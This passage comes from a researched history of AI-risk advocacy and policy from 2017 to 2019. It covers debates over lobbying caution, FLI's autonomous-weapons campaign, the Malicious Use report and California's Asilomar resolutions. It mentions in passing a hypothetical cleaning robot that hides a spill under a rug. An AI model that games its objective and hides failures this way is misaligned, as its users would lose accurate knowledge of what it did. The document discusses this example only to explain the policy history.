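Flynn argued that it is difficult to pass a law that is the exact opposite of one you recently lobbied for. 80,000 Hours had learned a similar lesson from its early promotion of "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate the money. It was not confident that this was the best option, but the idea easily attracted press coverage. According to the current version of its guide *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, many people still think earning to give is its top recommendation, despite several statements to the contrary.

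A simple calculation shows why waiting can be worthwhile. If a rule is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, and nobody can repeal it, getting it adopted now is worth 0 on average. If two years of research would reveal which it will do, a group that waits can push for the rule only if it is good, which is worth 5 on average.

But someone else may settle the question during those two years. If the chance of this is p, and the other party's rule does 4 units of harm, waiting is worth 5(1 − p) − 4p = 5 − 9p. Waiting is worse than acting at once if p is above about 56%.

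A commenter on Flynn's post, klevanoff, made this objection at the time. Claiming an inside view of policymaking in Washington, klevanoff argued that others would use the delay to promote their own policies and that people who gain influence early tend to keep it. If AI strategists did nothing, policy would still be made, but with less thought. China had just released a national AI strategy, and Washington think tanks were starting to hire. The prediction was a good one, since within two years of Flynn's post, the EU's experts, the OECD and two US bodies had all finished the texts that left alignment out or confined it to research.

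In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) says the usual argument for keeping options open has two premises: that an action would be irreversible, and that people who hold off can still take it later. Neither premise fits the lists of principles well. The lists were voluntary and fairly easy to amend, as the OECD's later changes showed, and nobody could comment on the EU draft once the consultation had closed.

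Early wording can persist, as the passage on value alignment did in the US research plans. But that passage expressed the alignment community's own idea, which persisted because it had reached the drafters early.

### Nobody knew which policies would help

Flynn listed questions he could not answer, such as whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, build a national AI lab, or hold developers strictly liable for accidents. He had heard thoughtful people make at least minimally plausible arguments that government regulation and public attention to AI risk might be harmful, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cybersecurity might be beneficial. They were exploring possibilities rather than defending these positions, but the arguments were hard to dismiss, so the field was not ready to lobby for much.

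Policies were hard to evaluate because their effects depended on how AI would develop. Ben Garfinkel, one of Flynn's reviewers, contrasted steady progress, like that of industrial technology, with a sudden jump from present systems to ones that outperform people at nearly everything. He wanted researchers to be able to say in which scenarios a policy would help, but said they could not do so yet. Flynn thought that few people had the talent to sort out such tangled questions, and that most policy work would have to wait until they had done so.

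It was not clear that the wait would ever end. Three years later, in late 2020, Muehlhauser still had no concrete list of goals to pursue. klevanoff had written that AI strategy is full of "wicked problems", on which confidence will always be low, so at some point more research is no longer worth doing. Publishing a recommendation can also be a way to learn, because supporters and critics then start working on it.

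Another reader of Flynn's post doubted that theory was the right method. This reader wrote that if ten clever effective altruists generated hypotheses about the medical establishment, someone with years of experience in it could refute them within minutes. Governments are complex organizations too, and the way to understand them might be to work with them on less important issues first. On this view, taking part in a consultation about ordinary AI products would have been useful training, even if it had no effect on policy.

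Uncertainty was also a better reason to avoid some proposals than others. Strict liability could make developers more careful or drive them abroad. An EU assessment list that asked developers how they check that a system pursues its intended goal seems less likely to have done much damage. A weak check might have given false reassurance, but the HLEG's questions about fairness and explainability carried the same risk. Flynn's robust recommendations could reasonably have included such a question.

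### Alarm may start a race

A government told that AI could become the most powerful technology in history may decide to build it before its rivals do. Bostrom and colleagues wrote that developers in such a race may invest less in safety research, refuse to delay a launch for testing, and reject control methods that make their systems slower or more expensive. Flynn added that an arms race is much easier to start than to stop.

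This fear shaped how the community worked for years, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. People concerned about superintelligence tried to prevent it quietly, to avoid attention that might set off a race to build it. The article cites Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a warning that had the opposite of its intended effect. The book brought the danger to a wide audience, but it also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

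By the autumn of 2017, though, governments were already hearing about AI as a source of national power. Policymakers in Washington had paid little attention to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, klevanoff wrote, but they had noticed Vladimir Putin's remarks that September about AI's strategic importance. First impressions matter, so it would be better for officials to hear about AI first as a safety problem than as a military advantage. If safety researchers stayed silent, they would not stop a race, and they would leave the subject to people who were less worried about one.

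The risk also depends on what the researchers say. A prediction that superintelligence will decide the balance of power could well encourage a race, but a military seems very unlikely to start a crash program because of an example about a robot that hides a coffee stain under a rug.

### Talk of superintelligence may discredit the speaker

Most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, as their main scientific society had told the White House in 2016. Bostrom and colleagues called it a "speculative prospect" and treated its arrival as an assumption that readers could reject. An organization that raised the subject with officials risked losing their attention on other issues.

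It could also keep other organizations from being heard. Dalton and Vollmer, discussing how to avoid accidental harm, noted that the reputation of the first person to talk about safe AI development may become attached to the whole idea. Going first does damage if someone else would have introduced the subject better. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, who realized in 1847 that doctors could save patients by washing their hands. Infections on his unit fell sharply. But after miscommunications and conflicts, his colleagues came to regard him as a crank, and the hospital abandoned the practice. Thousands of patients died before later researchers proved him right.

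This reason for caution only partly fits the supply-side explanation. Researchers have to watch their words only if their audience is likely to dismiss the subject, so every proposal they withheld for this reason is partly evidence about the drafters. The White House had given researchers some cause for concern when it decided that fears about superintelligence should have little influence on current policy.

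However, a concern for credibility justifies careful wording, but not silence. Anyone worried about sounding like Semmelweis could have talked to the HLEG about a cleaning robot, the example used in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Many people talked about misuse instead, which was easier to raise.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if most groups in a field are careful, a single group acting alone can create a problem for all the others. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. In an example that 80,000 Hours quotes, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

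A group can launch a harmful campaign without being reckless. Suppose a public campaign about AI would do slightly more harm than good, with a value of −1. Five groups each estimate that value independently, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A group launches the campaign if its estimate is above zero, so the most optimistic group determines whether the campaign happens. Each group has about a 16% chance of overestimating the value by more than one standard deviation and going ahead. The probability that all five hold back is 0.841⁵, or 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one launches the campaign.

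80,000 Hours therefore advises people to consult others in their field and to drop a project if a significant minority expects it to do significant harm. Other possible rules can be compared by applying them to a harmful campaign worth −1 and a useful one worth +1.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful campaign goes ahead | Chance that a useful campaign goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One group alone | 16% | 84% |
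| Any one of five groups | 58% | Over 99% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | Under 1% | 42% |

Giving every group a veto almost eliminates harmful campaigns, but it also blocks more than half of the useful ones. A community that takes the curse too seriously can get results close to those in the table's bottom row. A majority vote does much better if the groups judge independently. Researchers who comment on each other's drafts and share a funder tend to make the same mistakes, so asking a colleague corrects fewer mistakes than the table suggests.

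The curse also requires that one group can cause the harm by itself, as the scientist at the conference could. A respondent to a consultation could not, because the drafters decided what went into the text. They would probably have ignored a bad proposal on alignment, so the main danger was to the community's reputation. 80,000 Hours itself treats colleagues' opinion that a project is harmful as a strong reason to stop, but not their opinion that it is pointless. It also warns about the opposite failure, in which qualified people notice a gap but do nothing because they assume somebody else is dealing with it.

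### Whether the advice changed what people did

Some participants remember being held back. In a 2023 online discussion, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, the organizer of a volunteer project that explains AI safety to the public wrote that the community's thinkers had very little faith in public debate and sometimes actively discouraged broad outreach. Another participant recalled that people at MIRI and on LessWrong, a web forum popular with the community, more or less actively resisted a marketing push aimed at mass persuasion. The attitude lasted beyond 2020. A 2022 contest for short arguments about AI risk was very controversial on LessWrong because it looked too much like advocacy, and one of the people behind it thought the reaction had deterred others from such work.

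These recollections are mostly about persuading the public, though, which is different from writing to officials. They also date from after ChatGPT's release, when the earlier neglect of outreach had come to look like a mistake.

Participants in the discussion gave reasons for the neglect of policy other than advice to wait. One said that in the early 2000s, people usually expected some bright person to build AGI in a basement, because insight would matter more than resources. If so, there would be no large company for a government to regulate. Another, who was involved with FHI around 2019, blamed a lack of staff. People there had discussed ways to prevent a feud between AI ethics and AI safety researchers, such as supporting visits to each other's conferences, but nobody had the time to carry them out.

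The organizations do not seem to have felt forbidden to speak. FHI, GovAI and CSER all sent comments to official drafters, and GovAI did so less than two years after Flynn's post. FLI campaigned publicly throughout. Flynn's advice allowed much of this, since it exempted robust recommendations and encouraged contact with government.

Caution probably had more influence on what these organizations offered and what funders paid for. Open Philanthropy worried about premature regulation but still funded CSET to do research, training and general advice, which is close to what Flynn had recommended. Nobody in the 2023 discussion describes writing a requirement on alignment and then deciding not to send it. If the advice affected the official texts, it more likely did so by keeping people from drafting such a requirement at all.

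### How participants judge the caution now

Flynn's post is now labeled "No longer endorsed". Others have changed their minds about government more openly. One researcher later said he was pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021 partly because he knew of no measures that seemed likely to help. He also assumed that AI would never alarm enough people to change the political situation before it was too late, which he now thinks is false. He still thinks it was unwise for people to seek powerful positions without admitting to themselves that they did not yet know what to do with them. He also still expects governments to do harm in some cases.

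In the 2023 discussion, a researcher said he had chosen to work at a company partly to advise people making important decisions, and that this plan had worked fairly well. But he had expected the community's demands to grow gradually as it convinced more people. If he had foreseen how suddenly attention would arrive, he would have wanted some very ambitious proposals ready in advance. In 2017, klevanoff had warned that AI would not remain neglected for long.

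Others in the discussion denied that the community had failed. They pointed out that it had been tiny and that its members had used their time well, as Jason Matheny had on the 2016 US research plan and at CSET. The commenter from FHI still thought senior staff had been right to put their effort into work such as Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which people at the UN later read. One participant said newspapers and governments took the risk seriously in 2023 because of about twenty years of groundwork. That groundwork may have shaped the response to ChatGPT, but most of these benefits came after the drafters of 2018 and 2019 had finished their lists.

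MIRI has made the most visible change. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that superintelligence built under present conditions would kill everyone. Its president, Nate Soares, has toured to promote a book they wrote together. The two met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices a month before Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco in March 2026. *Transformer* describes this as a reversal, because for decades they had treated persuading the public as a distraction.

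The head of CeSIA, a think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk, criticizes this caution in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post. He reports that almost all the think tanks whose staff discuss extinction risk freely with him obscure it in public. CeSIA removed the page about risks from its own website to look more institutional, which he now regards as an error. About ten organizations named no specific risk in their joint submission to an international consultation, because they feared that officials who disagreed with one risk would dismiss the whole letter. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own.

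He acknowledges that his organization would benefit if funders accepted his argument for more advocacy, and his examples are recent. But the examples show that organizations can leave a subject out of a consultation response to protect their credibility, even when they have the staff to respond and believe that the subject matters most. He also writes that AI policy is already partisan and the rules are already flawed, in reply to fears that advocacy will make AI a partisan issue or lock in bad rules.

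The commentator Anton Leicht still defends a form of caution. He told Transformer that a popular movement would have to take up causes such as child safety and opposition to data centers, and might drop extinction risk in the process. He also thinks a badly run campaign could waste the field's two main assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answered that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the result will reflect whichever organized groups take part. But Leicht objects to mass politics, and his approach depends on experts talking to officials, so it would have given the alignment community no reason to stay away from the expert groups of 2018 and 2019.

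## Policy work on misuse and autonomous weapons

Some AI-risk organizations engaged with governments despite the advice to wait. FLI campaigned against autonomous weapons from 2015, and in 2018 researchers from FHI and CSER led a report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. Both efforts were mainly about misuse, which better alignment would not prevent.

### FLI's weapons campaign

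An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. In July 2015 Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, announced an open letter against such weapons at a large AI research conference in Buenos Aires. The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH (2015), and FLI helped organize it, as its co-founder Max Tegmark wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015).

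The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They meant machines such as armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet preset criteria. They excluded cruise missiles and drones whose pilots choose every target. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of campaign groups, reprinted the full text.

The signatories' main argument was that if one major military power developed these weapons, others would almost certainly follow, leading to an arms race. Unlike nuclear bombs, the weapons need no rare materials, so they would become cheap, and terrorists and dictators would eventually buy them on the black market. The signatories also worried that a public backlash against AI weapons might hold back their own field and deprive society of its benefits.

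More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed the call for a ban on autonomous weapons by the time it was announced. The signatories, who later numbered more than 20,000, included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. CSER's co-founders Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price also signed, according to CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015).

Walsh organized a second letter in August 2017, addressed to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. IEEE Spectrum reported that 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries signed it. They timed it for 21 August, when a UN group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons was due to start work. The group did not meet that day because a few countries had not paid their contributions.

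FLI presented the letter as a call for a ban in Conn's *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (2017). But the letter itself, the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), does not use the word "ban". The founders urged governments to find "means to prevent an arms race", to protect civilians from misuse, and to avoid destabilizing effects. Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was more cautious than the press release. The founders also said that many of their engineers were eager to give the diplomats technical advice.

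The UN experts finally met in Geneva that November, with more than 70 countries taking part. During the meeting, Russell presented "Slaughterbots", a short fictional film he had made with FLI, at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In the film, tiny drones carry out assassinations and terrorist attacks, and Russell appears at the end to warn that the technology already exists. He and FLI wanted to put more pressure on the experts, according to Common Dreams (2017).

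In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a pledge that did not depend on the UN. Signatories of the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) undertake not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and call on governments to create strong international norms, regulations and laws against them. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) reports that more than 160 organizations and 2,400 individuals had signed when Tegmark announced the pledge at an AI conference in Stockholm. Google DeepMind signed as a company.

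Tegmark often compared autonomous weapons to biological ones. He argued in Cussins' *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (2017) that the ban on bioweapons had worked despite cheating, because it created such a strong stigma that there are almost no bioterror attacks. According to the pledge, though, autonomous weapons differ considerably from nuclear, chemical and biological ones, and a single group could start an arms race that the world lacks the tools to manage. These differences make a ban more urgent but harder to enforce.

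### Why the demand was easy to draft

Diplomats already knew how to write the kind of ban the campaigners wanted. The 1980 convention has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, so a ban on autonomous weapons could be another. The 2015 letter mentioned the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. An alignment researcher in 2017 had no such treaty to add to, and would first have had to persuade officials that an AI system's goals were something to regulate.

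A ban also has most of the parts of regulatory readiness:

| Part | What existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Agreement on how much human control is "meaningful" |
| Test | None for use in the field | A way to tell whether a person approved a strike |
| Pass mark | Zero such weapons | Nothing, under a full ban |
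| Responsible party | Countries that join the treaty | A way to reach other countries and armed groups |

Inspecting a weapon is a weak test of whether it is autonomous. The same drone could attack on its own or wait for a pilot's approval, depending on its software and its crew's orders, and examining the airframe would reveal little about either. Anews notes that even now, public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

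In December 2016, 123 countries still agreed to hold formal talks on autonomous weapons, and 19 were already calling for a ban. By April 2018, 26 countries, including China, supported some type of ban. Officials were willing to discuss a ban that they did not know how to verify, just as the HLEG was willing to require explanations that nobody could define.

Agreeing on a treaty has been much harder. In November 2026 the convention's members gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the members decide by consensus.

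This history counts against a simple version of the supply-side explanation, that drafters need only usable material. The campaigners supplied a short, specific demand, thousands of expert signatures and a suitable forum, and after eleven years they still have no treaty. However, a weapons ban would deprive armies of something they want, whereas a sentence on alignment in voluntary guidelines would not have.

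### The report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) examined how people might use AI to attack others and what could prevent it. Fifteen of its 26 authors came from the alignment community or its main funder, with seven at FHI, four at CSER, three at OpenAI and one at Open Philanthropy. The other 11 included computer security specialists, researchers from a defense think tank, and Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. FLI paid for part of the work.

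*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 for experts on AI safety, drones, computer security, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Brundage and colleagues then did further research and developed representative attack scenarios, but they did not run experiments or estimate how likely each attack was. They considered only technology that already existed, at least as an early demonstration, or that was plausible within five years.

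They divided the threats into three security domains:

- **Digital:** AI could automate hacking or the writing of fraudulent messages.
- **Physical:** An attacker could crash self-driving cars, or release thousands of small drones that no team of pilots could steer by hand.
- **Political:** A government could use AI to analyze surveillance data on its citizens, and propagandists could use it to target messages or fake videos.

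AI can change a threat without introducing a new kind of crime, as fraudulent email shows. A thief can send one crude message to a million people and fool few of them, or spend an hour studying a single victim and write something convincing. A program that researches each victim and writes a personal message would let the thief send convincing messages to many people, including those who were previously not worth an hour of work.

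The report makes four main recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses.
- AI researchers should consider misuse when they set priorities, and should contact the people concerned when they foresee a harmful application.
- The AI field should adopt methods from fields with more experience of technology that can help or harm, such as computer security.
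- More kinds of people should join the discussion, including civil society groups and the general public.

No official could have turned these into a binding rule without a lot of further work. Brundage and colleagues called the report exploratory and preferred to point out areas for research rather than make "highly specific technical or policy proposals that may not be viable". Some of their research ideas were fairly concrete, though, including security features in AI chips, a risk assessment before researchers publish sensitive results, and red teaming, in which a company has experts attack its own systems to find weaknesses.

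The recommendations also reflect the caution of the time. Participants at the workshop feared that badly informed officials would write poor rules, and that researchers would avoid the subject in case discussing it damaged their field's reputation or led to premature regulation. The first recommendation therefore includes a warning to policymakers not to impede research unless the benefits justify it. Carrick Flynn, who had advised against proposing concrete policy too early, co-wrote the paper.

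Brundage and colleagues explicitly left alignment out of their report, which was about intentional harm. They distinguished that subject from AI safety, which they described as the effort to make systems "reliably achieve the goals their designers and users intend" without unintended harm. This is very close to the definition of alignment used here, so a drafter who read the report would have found a usable one-line description of alignment in it.

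Brundage and colleagues also excluded indirect harms such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise without malice, including a race in which developers neglect safety and a conflict that escalates because autonomous weapons act so quickly. They called these dangers "real, important, and urgent" but beyond the report's scope. The 2015 weapons letter had been mostly about a similar race, so the two projects covered different parts of the problem.

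### What reached the EU's documents

In December 2018, ten months after the report, the European Commission published its Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence, prepared with EU member countries. Section 2.7 calls for a better understanding of how AI could help the security sector, how to protect AI from attack, and how to deal with "any potential abuse of AI for malicious purposes". The report also covers the last two subjects, and the quoted phrase is close to the report's title.

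The evidence shows only that the report came before the passage, not that it inspired it. When Avin and Belfield sent the HLEG CSER's reply, which drew heavily on the report, they quoted section 2.7. They wrote that they had consulted several European governments about the report's recommendations since its publication. Governments helped to write the plan, so the recommendations may have reached it that way, but Avin and Belfield did not name the governments or claim any credit for the passage.

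The Commission could also have found the idea elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues mention a US congressional hearing, a White House workshop and a Department of Homeland Security report that had all raised malicious use earlier. The first item in section 2.7, on what AI can do for the security sector, was not a main concern of their report. Their report may have helped to make the subject familiar in European capitals, but an official could have written the passage without it.

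The draft guidelines from the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) that same month had a separate passage on autonomous weapons. Section 5.4 uses the campaign's vocabulary, describing weapons that operate "without meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets". Noel Sharkey of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had used both "meaningful human control" and "critical functions" in a statement that FLI published a year earlier. The HLEG warned of an uncontrollable arms race and of malfunctions that nobody deals with. It also noted that such weapons might reduce collateral damage, for instance by sparing children.

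The passage ends by supporting the European Parliament's resolution of 12 September 2018, which called for a common, legally binding position on the weapons. The resolution is therefore a more likely immediate source than anything FLI wrote. Tallinn sat on the expert group and had signed the 2015 letter, but the draft does not record who proposed the passage. FLI was also only one part of a much larger campaign, so its influence on the wording cannot be separated from the rest of the campaign's.

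The final guidelines of April 2019 still listed autonomous weapons as an example of a critical concern, warned of an arms race and supported the Parliament's resolution. The experts had disagreed about the whole section on critical concerns, but in the draft they described only the part on long-term risks as "highly controversial". An elected body had already taken a position on weapons, which probably helped because the experts could endorse its resolution instead of arguing for a view of their own.

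Even so, the weapons passage was not part of the guidelines' seven requirements. It expressed concern about one use of AI and included no steps for developers of other products to take.

### Why these subjects and not alignment

AI-risk organizations may have put so much effort into misuse and weapons because they saw this work as a first step toward policy on alignment, or simply because the people involved thought these issues were important. This effort may also have displaced work on alignment by using up the few people available.

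The letters, the pledge and the accompanying statements do not mention a plan to use this work as a first step. The work would still have been good preparation. Russell met arms control diplomats, the report's first recommendation would have put officials in regular contact with technical researchers, and a weapons treaty would have been a precedent for international limits on AI. Some participants may have hoped for these benefits and had little reason to say so in a letter to the UN, but a private hope is weak evidence of a strategy.

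The report comes closest to connecting misuse with alignment in its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues wrote there that much had been published on accidents with highly capable AI, then raised a different long-term danger. Future systems might have a "just add your own goals" property, which would let someone with little expertise give a powerful system a dangerous purpose. They wanted preparations to begin at once. This connects present misuse with advanced AI, but the worry is still about who chooses the goals, and a system that would pursue any goal its user gave it would have to be quite well aligned with that user.

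There is better evidence that work on misuse took time away from alignment, at least for policy staff. The report lists its authors in order of contribution, and the first two, Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, were among the few people in the community who could have written a proposal on alignment for officials. Avin and Haydn Belfield later used CSER's reply to the HLEG mainly to promote methods from the report.

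It is harder to show that alignment lost much as a result. Dario Amodei, a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was listed last of the report's 26 authors, so it probably took little of his time. Signing an open letter takes minutes, and Russell published the main papers on assistance games with his Berkeley colleagues in 2016, between the first weapons letter and the film. The report and all four of FLI's appeals also came out before the HLEG published its draft. The clearest conflict was over what to put in CSER's reply, but there is no sign that its authors had an alignment proposal ready and set it aside.

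The participants' explanations mostly fit the third reading. Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, said he signed the 2017 letter because using AI in autonomous weapons "hurts my sense of ethics". He also feared it would lead to a dangerous escalation and harm AI's good applications. Russell described swarms of lethal microdrones as new weapons of mass destruction. Walsh objected to letting machines decide who lives and dies because they "do not have the ethics to do so".

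Russell told Gizmodo that he also made the film because ministers and military lawyers were still arguing about whether a machine could ever be "truly autonomous" while the technology for scalable weapons advanced. He considered those philosophical distinctions irrelevant.

Brundage and colleagues said they chose malicious use as the report's topic because it had received less attention than unintentional harms such as algorithmic bias. Nobody had yet analyzed it comprehensively. Neglect is a common reason for choosing a research topic. Alignment was neglected in policy too, but it already had a technical literature, which the report cites.

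People with a strategic motive might have given the same public reasons, so these statements are not conclusive on their own. The breadth of support is better evidence. Most of the 116 company founders and the thousands of researchers who signed had no known connection to alignment work, and would have had no reason to join a roundabout campaign for it. The best explanation for the weapons campaign is therefore that its supporters sincerely considered the issue a priority. Sincerity is also a good explanation for the report, although a secondary motive is more plausible there because its authors shared an interest in advanced AI.

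By early 2019 the alignment community had contacts in several European governments, experience of addressing the UN, and a long list of ideas on misuse that CSER could send to the HLEG. It had no comparable list on alignment, because the people who knew how to write for officials had spent the previous two years on misuse and autonomous weapons.

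## The Asilomar value alignment principle and what policymakers did with it

The alignment community had at least one sentence on alignment that policy drafters could have copied. In January 2017, participants at an FLI conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles for AI, the tenth of which was called "Value Alignment". This was nearly two years before the HLEG published its draft. California's legislature endorsed all 23 principles in 2018. The HLEG worked from a project that had merged the Asilomar list with five others, and the merged list left the sentence out.

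### How participants chose the principles

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began by reading reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiling a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They looked for overlaps, reduced the list to a set of principles, and asked conference attendees for changes and additions. According to FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they had revised the set significantly by the time the conference began.

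At Asilomar, small groups went through the principles. They added several, improved others, and in some cases produced rival versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed all the participants on every version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants.

The participants came from universities and companies. Gizmodo mentions engineers, programmers, roboticists, physicists, economists, philosophers, ethicists and legal scholars. Anthony Aguirre of FLI said the organizers wanted a diverse group but also wanted to rely on AI developers' expertise. Neither account mentions government officials, who would have had to put the principles into practice.

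Each principle needed support from 90% of participants, but fewer than 90% may have agreed with the whole list. If every principle had exactly 90% support and people objected independently, about 9% (0.9²³) would have agreed with all 23. The real share was probably much higher, since the same few people may have objected to several principles and some principles may have had more support. People could also support a principle while disliking what it implied. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with principle 19, which warns against assuming that there are limits to future AI capabilities, but it bothered him because it seemed to suggest that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He was more worried about job losses and terrorists.

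### What principle 10 asks for

Principle 10 covers "highly autonomous" AI systems. Developers should give them "goals and behaviors" that "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". The full list, reprinted in a California legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), has two other principles that sound similar:

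- Principle 11, on human values, says AI systems should be "compatible with ideals of human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity".
- Principle 16, on human control, says people should decide "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", which are there to serve "human-chosen objectives".

A cleaning robot that hides a spill under a rug does not violate anyone's dignity or rights, so it complies with principle 11. It arguably complies with principle 16 too, because its owner chose to have a robot clean the floors and chose its objective. Only principle 10 concerns whether the robot's goal is the right one. Anca Dragan of CHAI explained principle 10 in much the same way, saying that robots will not revolt, but "they'll just try to optimize whatever we tell them to do".

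Alignment with human values, as in principle 10, still differs from alignment with what a system's designers or users intend. A robot that maps a house for a burglar does what its user wants, but few people would say it was acting on human values. Francesca Rossi, a researcher at IBM, called principle 10 the one closest to her heart, but wanted it to cover more than highly autonomous systems. She thought it should also apply when a person works closely with an AI system or makes the final decision, and that this person should be sure the system's values match their own. Her version is closer to alignment with the user's intentions. Few products in 2017 were highly autonomous, but her version would also have covered software that advises a doctor or a judge, which officials were already worried about.

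| Part of readiness | What principle 10 provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Goals and behaviour that align with human values | Whose values, and how autonomous is "highly autonomous" |
| Test | None, although it calls for assurance | A method of providing the assurance |
| Pass mark | No lapses at all, if "throughout their operation" is literal | A standard that a developer could show it had met |
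| Responsible party | The designer, by implication | Duties for companies that deploy the system |

The participants knew the definition was incomplete. Principle 2, on research funding, lists "What set of values should AI be aligned with" among the thorny questions that still need work. They were also more careful about safety than about value alignment. Principle 6 says AI systems should be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible", a qualification that principle 10 lacks.

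A regulator could not have enforced principle 10, but it was about as ready for a list of voluntary principles as explainability, which the HLEG included without an agreed definition or a threshold for compliance. Drafters using the research papers on corrigibility and value learning had to find a principle in the mathematics, whereas FLI had already written this one for them.

### California endorses the list

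Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the California State Assembly, introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 (ACR 215) on 5 April 2018. The Assembly adopted it on 25 June, according to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018). Nobody voted against it at any stage. LegiScan's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists votes of 10 to 0 in the Assembly's privacy committee, 5 to 0 in the Senate's judiciary committee, and 39 to 0 in the full Senate on 30 August. Its 73 sponsors included 52 Democrats and 20 Republicans.

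Legislators discussed the 23 principles on the floor for six minutes in the Assembly and five in the Senate, according to CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018), though the two committee hearings were longer.

Kiley recommended the list mainly by naming its signers. He told Techwire that they included the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple, and that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had endorsed it. After the Senate vote, he said the resolution recognized shared values and would help California keep its competitive edge in AI. He did not single out any of the principles.

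ACR 215, a concurrent resolution of the California legislature, expresses support for the principles as "guiding values for the development of artificial intelligence and of related public policy". Such a resolution states the opinion of both houses, does not go to the governor for signature, and creates no legal obligations. The Future of Life Institute called the vote historic, but acknowledged in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

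There is little sign that anything followed from it. When the Assembly's privacy committee returned to the principles in 2023, it wrote that using them in policy decisions "could help" protect Californians, but it mentioned no law that had used them. The related bills it listed dealt with automated decisions, a new state AI office and a legal definition of AI. As the committee summarized them, none would have required a developer to check a system's goals.

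### The second resolution

In June 2023 another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced ACR 96, which the privacy committee called "virtually identical" to ACR 215. It did well at first, passing the committee 10 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 0 on 14 August, and the Senate sent it to its judiciary committee nine days later, according to CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023).

The California legislature never adopted ACR 96. A concurrent resolution needs both houses, and the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) for 30 November prints a message in which the Senate returns ACR 96 "without further action". CalMatters lists the resolution as failed. However, AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as having become law on 30 November 2024. AGORA probably mistook the date of the resolution's last entry in the Journal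 for the date of enactment.

The Journal gives no reason for the Senate's inaction, and a committee can let a resolution lapse without anyone opposing it. But the legislature had found another list. On 23 August 2023, the day the Senate sent ACR 96 to committee, California formally filed a resolution on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, as LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) shows. The Blueprint has five principles:

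- safe and effective systems;
- protection against algorithmic discrimination;
- data privacy;
- notice and explanation;
- human alternatives, consideration and fallback.

Alignment is not one of the principles on this list. The legislature committed itself to "examining and implementing" these principles in laws on automated systems, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, whereas the Asilomar resolutions only expressed support.

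Hoover's explanation of ACR 96 shows how easily a reader could overlook principle 10, value alignment. He described the Asilomar list as though it were a typical list of AI principles, saying that the resolution included "ethical principles such as safety, fairness, privacy, and accountability". His summary omits value alignment but includes fairness, even though none of the 23 principles has fairness in its title and the word "fair" appears only in a research question about legal systems.

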